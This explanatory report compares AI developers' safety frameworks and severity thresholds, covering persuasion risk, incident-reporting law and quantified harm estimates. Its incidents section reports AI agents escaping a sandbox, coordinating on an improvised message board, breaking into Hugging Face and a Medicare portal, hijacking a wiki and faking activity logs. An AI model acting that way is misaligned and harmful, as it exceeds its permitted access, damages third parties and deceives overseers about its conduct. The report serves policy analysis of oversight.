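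Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing its models for persuasion before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated media, told them this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other think tanks, said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. Her objection is partly to the threshold itself, since harm to one child falls far below thousands of casualties.

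Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their models were "inching up" on it. The Medium ratings give her concern some support, but they don't show that OpenAI acted because its models were getting closer to the risk.

In the fullest reply, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. thezvi accepts the purpose of that requirement, since people can often cope with a harm that they can correct later. But persuasion could prevent the correction by dissuading the people who would have to make it. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince its own testers that it wasn't at that level.

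This argument is strongest for models far more persuasive than those of 2025. Voters who regret their choice can usually reverse it at the next election, unless the winner has changed the rules by then. Tracking a risk is meant to prompt testing before the harm is irreversible, and a company that waits until then may have trouble noticing that it is too late. thezvi was willing to leave milder forms of persuasion to OpenAI's other teams.

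An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, thought it reasonable for the company to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. His point about ambiguity has support, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, which is persuasion that most people would welcome.

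Later experiments weaken the claim that persuasion is too hard to test. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 50% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

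A study in *Nature* that month tested how chatbots affected voters' views before real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were roughly ten points. A shift of a few points could decide a close race, but it falls far short of convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which a campaign can't make voters do.

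These experiments suggest that persuasion could meet OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, because a company can compare people's views before and after a conversation. They don't show how much severe harm a shift of four or ten points would cause, which is a harder question.

### Google DeepMind and the European rules

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. The level concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior substantially in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind said the level applied its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people, and promised to work further on measuring the risk.

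Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm at severe scale" may cover damage spread over many conversations. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't require harm to be immediate or irremediable. Neither company has published an estimate of the damage, so their decisions may also reflect different guesses about how persuasive models will become.

When Goldman and Kahn wrote in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament feared that a draft of the EU's code of practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code made assessing harmful manipulation mandatory, so OpenAI covers the subject again in its Frontier Governance Framework.

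| Document | Capability threshold for persuasion or manipulation? | Main way of managing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Yes, four levels | Tests before release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | No | Outside the framework |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Yes, one critical level | Tests and, if needed, safeguards before release |
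| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | No | Mostly monitoring after release |

The return is only partial, since OpenAI writes that its approach to manipulation is still in the "early stages". Monitoring works well against influence operations because investigators can look for many accounts pushing the same message. It works less well against a model that subtly steers each user, because no single conversation has to look suspicious.

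### Four incidents below the thresholds

Four events from 2025 and 2026 show which rules apply in practice:

| Event | Known harm | Did SB 53 require a report? | Other rules that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | One death | No, the law was not yet in force | Product liability and negligence law |
| Takeover of a German wiki, May 2026 | Disruption of a website | No | German computer crime law |
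| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, mid-2026 | Access to non-public files | Probably not | Australian criminal and privacy law |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stolen credentials and limited private data | No, according to a state official | US computer crime law; an investigation by California's attorney general |

The Hugging Face breach was a large operation that did little measurable damage. OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took limited private data. The agents were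 looking for answers to a hacking test, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and laws in New York and Illinois define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth requires that the model use deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

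Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably met some of these conditions. The agents got around their restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, it wasn't clear whether the agents had tried to hide this. Mission Local reported that the later outside investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to see whether models would attack a real company. KQED reads the exclusion for tests more broadly, as covering what OpenAI was doing. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to show, because the breach caused no injuries and only limited financial damage.

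At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. AEI, a think tank, concluded that none of the three state laws would have required a report. Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach.

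Ordinary computer crime law has no death threshold, but it could be hard to apply to the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act's main offenses require intentional or knowing access, and no person appears to have directed the agents to break in. Prosecutors might have to argue about what OpenAI's staff knew and when. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation.

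The OECD's incident monitor has a much lower threshold. In OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated explanation classes the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure. That label seems a stretch for a site that hosts models and data, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view. But the monitor records events for study, so a doubtful entry does little harm.

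In the Medicare breach, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed repeated access blocks, entered non-public parts of a government statistics portal and wrote files to an internal server, according to AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*. That database dates the breach to 18 June 2026, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. The portal held aggregate data on health spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

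The lack of personal information limits what privacy law can do, because Australia's data breach notification rules protect personal information rather than government files in general. Criminal law on unauthorized access may still apply, and the law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how both bodies of law might deal with AI agents. Albanese objected to the breach itself and also said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

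OpenAI took even longer to disclose the German wiki incident. It didn't confirm that its agents had hijacked the site until Reuters reported it in September, according to Nolan (2026). California's SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, so it didn't require OpenAI to disclose it sooner.

The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, was the most serious of these four events, though it involved no hacking. He died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that its design was defective. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help.

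SB 53 probably would not have required a report of the death even if it had been in force, because a harmful conversation doesn't clearly involve a loss of control over the model or theft of its weights. California passed a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, in the same session. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

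### What the other rules can and can't do

Usage policies and model behavior rules apply to harms of any size. OpenAI can ban a user for one scam or train a model to refuse one dangerous request. Small harms may therefore be handled faster under these rules than under a framework built around catastrophes. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers alongside a community safety report, without having to show that the danger met the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

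But OpenAI writes these rules, enforces them and can change them. They are also designed for customers using a finished product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't customers, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so its main protections against misuse were absent.

OpenAI's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers a wider range of incidents than the law requires it to report, and OpenAI says staff check whether they must report each one to a regulator. If California receives a report, the public may never see it, because SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

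Product liability can apply even when only one person is injured. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy, which suggested that courts might treat a chatbot app as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and covers medically recognized psychological harm. Victims still generally have to show a defect and a causal link, which can be difficult when someone was in distress before the conversations with the chatbot began.

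Lawsuits are a poor remedy for harms to a whole society. A voter can't sue over a chatbot persuading a neighbor, or collect damages for the loss of democracy. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Elsewhere, protection against election manipulation and concentrated power comes mostly from older laws written without AI in mind.

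### Should frameworks cover smaller harms?

The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to pay attention to small events, because several came before it. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had provided only for installing software. A team at OpenAI noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident didn't understand the significance of these events.

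That incident came on 4 July, when heavy activity by the agents crashed the service. The security team closed one route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

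OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued that small-scale misuse would probably come first and give a company time to react. The small events did come first here, but that helps only if someone recognizes them and tells the people who can stop the work.

Small harms also matter when they don't warn of anything larger. Suppose one kind of misuse is certain to kill 200 people a year, while another has a 1% yearly chance of killing 10,000. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year from the first and 100 from the second, but only the second meets OpenAI's severity threshold. A company that cared only about expected harm would give the first more attention.

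OpenAI says a high threshold keeps attention on the worst risks. Precautions can also be expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds roughly 20% to computing costs. Some of that cost could be shared across harms, since a monitor that looks for hacking can also look for fraud, but pandemic specialists' time is harder to share in this way.

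The attention argument is convincing when someone else handles the smaller harm. Police investigate poisonings, banks look for fraud, and families can go to court. The argument is much weaker for persuasion and concentrated power, where few institutions measure the damage and a company may be the only one that can see how people use its models.

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report incidents that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security, even if nobody has been hurt. Because such a report takes little work, the law could require it for a wide range of events and keep heavier duties for a narrower set. Companies could file less urgent reports at regular intervals, with some details combined or made anonymous. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would probably have had to tell California about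 the Hugging Face breach, and perhaps about the message board in May, while its specialists continued to concentrate on attacks that could kill thousands.

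## Do figures make a safety framework work better than descriptions?

Figures make it easier for outsiders to check what a developer has promised, but there is little public evidence that they affect how a developer rates a particular model. OpenAI defines severe harm with figures, yet it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity without publishing an estimate of the deaths or losses the model could cause. Some researchers who favor figures want developers to use them mainly earlier, when deciding which abilities are dangerous.

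### The case for figures

Anterola, Ball and colleagues argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Because the thresholds are hard to compare, a company can adopt a weaker one and still claim a commitment similar to its rivals', who then feel pressure to weaken their own. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds that every company would measure in the same way, though any company could set stricter ones.

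Their main example is from April 2026, when two new models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model High, which triggered safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the stronger result triggered nothing, though Anthropic limited access to the model anyway. The policy lacked a whole category rather than a number, but a dollar figure in its definition of catastrophe would have given readers a reason to ask why it left out attacks that could cost that much.

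Figures also make changes easier to see. xAI lowered its figure from 100 deaths to 50 and then removed it, which anyone could see by comparing the versions. When Google DeepMind replaced "mass casualty event" with "expected harm at severe scale", readers couldn't tell whether it had raised the threshold, lowered it or kept it the same. Still, a figure doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework. Anthropic and xAI both removed their figures without explaining why.

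Vague wording can also let a company decide what it meant after testing a model. In the safety report for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" give "significant help" to people working on novel weapons, if its threshold is taken at face value. It said this very literal reading didn't match the risks the policy was about, and revised the threshold a month later. A death count would not have prevented this problem, because the unclear words described the model's help rather than the harm.

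In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose limiting risk directly, using a severity figure combined with a probability. They consider such a limit more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to choose the risk limit first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions about a model.

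Suppose a company decides that its model must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people, and its experts expect ten serious attempts a year. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000. A laboratory trial would need tens of thousands of participants to detect such a small difference, so staff would have to use judgment to turn the limit into a test they could run. But outsiders could at least question the assumption of ten attempts.

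SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, argues that developers' frameworks often lack the rigor of other high-risk industries. Its 2025 paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, calls for quantitative metrics and clearly defined thresholds. Nuclear power, for instance, moved over time from qualitative to quantitative assessment. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has similar records of AI-assisted attacks.

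Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, respond to that objection in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* by advising companies to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" while data is scarce. Their recommendations also cover persuasion, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, even though these harms have no natural death count.

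### The case against figures

Estimates for events that have never happened are weak, and biological weapons are the clearest case. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological attacks. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and planned to multiply the chances of success at each stage. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can check estimates of attempts, success rates or casualties against real data. The paper gives no casualty estimate and describes what researchers would need to measure first.

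This is a better argument against estimating likelihood than against defining severity. A company that sets its threshold at 1,000 deaths only has to judge whether an attack could plausibly kill that many people, not how often anyone will try. Even that can be difficult for attacks like the one on the Tokyo subway, whose toll depended heavily on the attackers' methods. But a company that uses the word "severe" has to make the same judgment whenever it applies its definition.

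A figure can also look more precise than it is. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test of hands-on biological knowledge has a guideline score of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90.00%. Both scores are given to two decimal places, but whether Astra passed the 80% mark depended on how OpenAI treated refusals.

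Scores become outdated as well. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

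Severity thresholds are less exposed to this problem, because a model can't learn to change a threshold of 1,000 deaths. A company could still game the figure by writing threat models in which at most 900 people die. It might also avoid figures because they could make it easier for California to prove that the company had broken its own framework. That could explain why xAI removed its figures, though there is no direct evidence for it.

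A framework can use another kind of number for harms that nobody can count in deaths or dollars. Anterola and colleagues considered it infeasible to model the harm from automated AI research, so they proposed a threshold at which a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Meeting that threshold doesn't establish that the result would be severe.

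The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, neither rejects severity figures nor recommends a particular one. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls capability thresholds "current best practice" and adds that companies may also define thresholds by the likelihood or severity of specific risks. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of setting any threshold partly to the "nascent understanding of AI risk". That view suits members that have published no figures, but people outside the industry share it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) also considered it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

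In its June 2025 technical report, the Frontier Model Forum added that deciding which risks are acceptable in return for AI's benefits requires "inclusive public discourse". This is a serious objection to a company choosing its own number, because the people who might die had no say in it. However, a company that promises to prevent "severe" harm has also chosen a threshold, and the public can't debate that threshold unless the company discloses it.

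### What happens when researchers calculate the harm?

Cyberattacks are easier to model than biological attacks because there are records of past crimes. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models, each dividing one type of attack into steps. The researchers estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they strike, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They report "systematic uplift" in the efficacy, speed and reach of attacks. But according to Anterola and colleagues, a panel of human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses.

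Anterola and colleagues went on to produce a dollar figure. For each type of attack, they calculated:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They did this with and without AI and added up the differences. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They concluded that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year.

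The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The second and third rows below scale the paper's central figure in proportion to the starting estimate, as its model does:

| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year without AI | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year without AI | $135.8 billion |
| Defenses using AI prevent 75% of the added harm from common attacks | $30.7 billion |
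| Defenses using AI prevent all of the added harm from common attacks | About $18.25 billion |

"Common attacks" means phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, which account for almost three quarters of the central estimate. The uncertainty is wider than the table shows, because the paper's other inputs are its authors' judgments, and they have not yet calculated how errors in those inputs would combine.

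Every row is far above California's $1 billion and below $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold. Neither comparison is exact, because the model adds up losses from a year of mostly small crimes, while California's law requires a single incident. The $67.9 billion could therefore be correct even if no single attack qualified as catastrophic under that law.

The calculation is more useful for judging safeguards. To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. This target depends on the same uncertain inputs, but an auditor can compare it with the company's measurements of how often attackers get past its controls.

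However, Anterola and colleagues don't use the dollar estimate to set their own cyber threshold. A model would cross the lowest threshold they propose if it could complete the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. They write that this rule would still apply if the harm figures changed. Like Koessler and colleagues, they rely on a capability threshold for the test.

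For biology, the alternative to modeling is to ask experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Nobody can check the estimate against past attacks, but because the question specified a death count, the experts were all judging events above the same minimum size.

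### Did an estimate of damage play a part in the Astra rating?

No published evidence suggests that figures made a safety framework work better than descriptions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. The September post that confirmed the rating applies two criteria, both about what the model can do, and contains no estimate of deaths or losses.

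According to the system card, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours, without expert guidance. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI's experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that Astra met the Critical threshold. The published assessment does not include a calculation of what such attacks would cost.

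OpenAI mentions money only when it explains what its safeguards must prevent. It lists three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". That phrase would normally mean billions or tens of billions, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets its threshold for severe harm at hundreds of billions. OpenAI may have used the phrase loosely, or it may be preparing for attacks smaller than its own definition of severe harm. Its internal safeguards report, which contains details OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, could include damage estimates.

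A damage figure probably wouldn't have settled the most obvious question about the rating, which is what counts as a "hardened" target. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts had reached a different result with their browser and operating system. Deciding between the two results would require an agreed meaning of "hardened".

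A figure could have helped more with the decision to release Astra. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, up from 59% for its predecessor. Monitors and account checks should catch some of the remaining 8.5%. Whether the rest are acceptable depends on how much damage they could do, and OpenAI has not published an estimate that would let outsiders judge.

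### Risk in words at Anthropic

Anthropic has no severity figure in its policy, and the main conclusions of its first report under version 3 are also in words. In the summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company rates four threats:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research | "Very low" |
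| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The summary gives no death or dollar figures for any of them. Anthropic concludes from these ratings that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion implies some view of how large the possible costs are.

In explaining why sabotage matters, Anthropic says it prioritizes forms that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms. A 50% increase would raise a 1% chance to 1.5%, or a 0.01% chance to 0.015%. In both cases, sabotage adds half as much expected harm as the original threat. Anthropic can therefore rank sabotage against that threat without estimating how many people would die, but outsiders can't tell whether the added harm is a hundred expected deaths or a million.

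Descriptions also make it hard to tell how much a risk has changed. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can't tell from the two labels whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. However, Anthropic reasoned more formally about this threat in the August report than about automated research or weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong.

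Outsiders can still challenge a rating expressed in words. The nonprofit METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research. METR could examine the evidence and logic without a death count, but a reviewer who thought the risk was ten times higher than Anthropic believed would have no number to correct.

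### Do graders reward figures?

SaferAI also grades developers on how well they manage risk. Its scores from July 2025 show little connection with whether a company had put figures in its definition of severe harm:

| Developer | Score | Figures in its definition at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
| Meta | 22% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | No |
| xAI | 18% | Yes, in a draft |

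Five companies are too few to show that figures make no difference, and the scores cover many other practices. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published a fuller assessment that December, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them between 8% and 35%. They found that companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept. SaferAI campaigns for such numbers, so its grades aren't independent evidence that frameworks with numbers work better.

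Neither OpenAI's figures nor xAI's amounted to a risk tolerance, because they specified how bad an outcome had to be but not what probability of it each company would accept.
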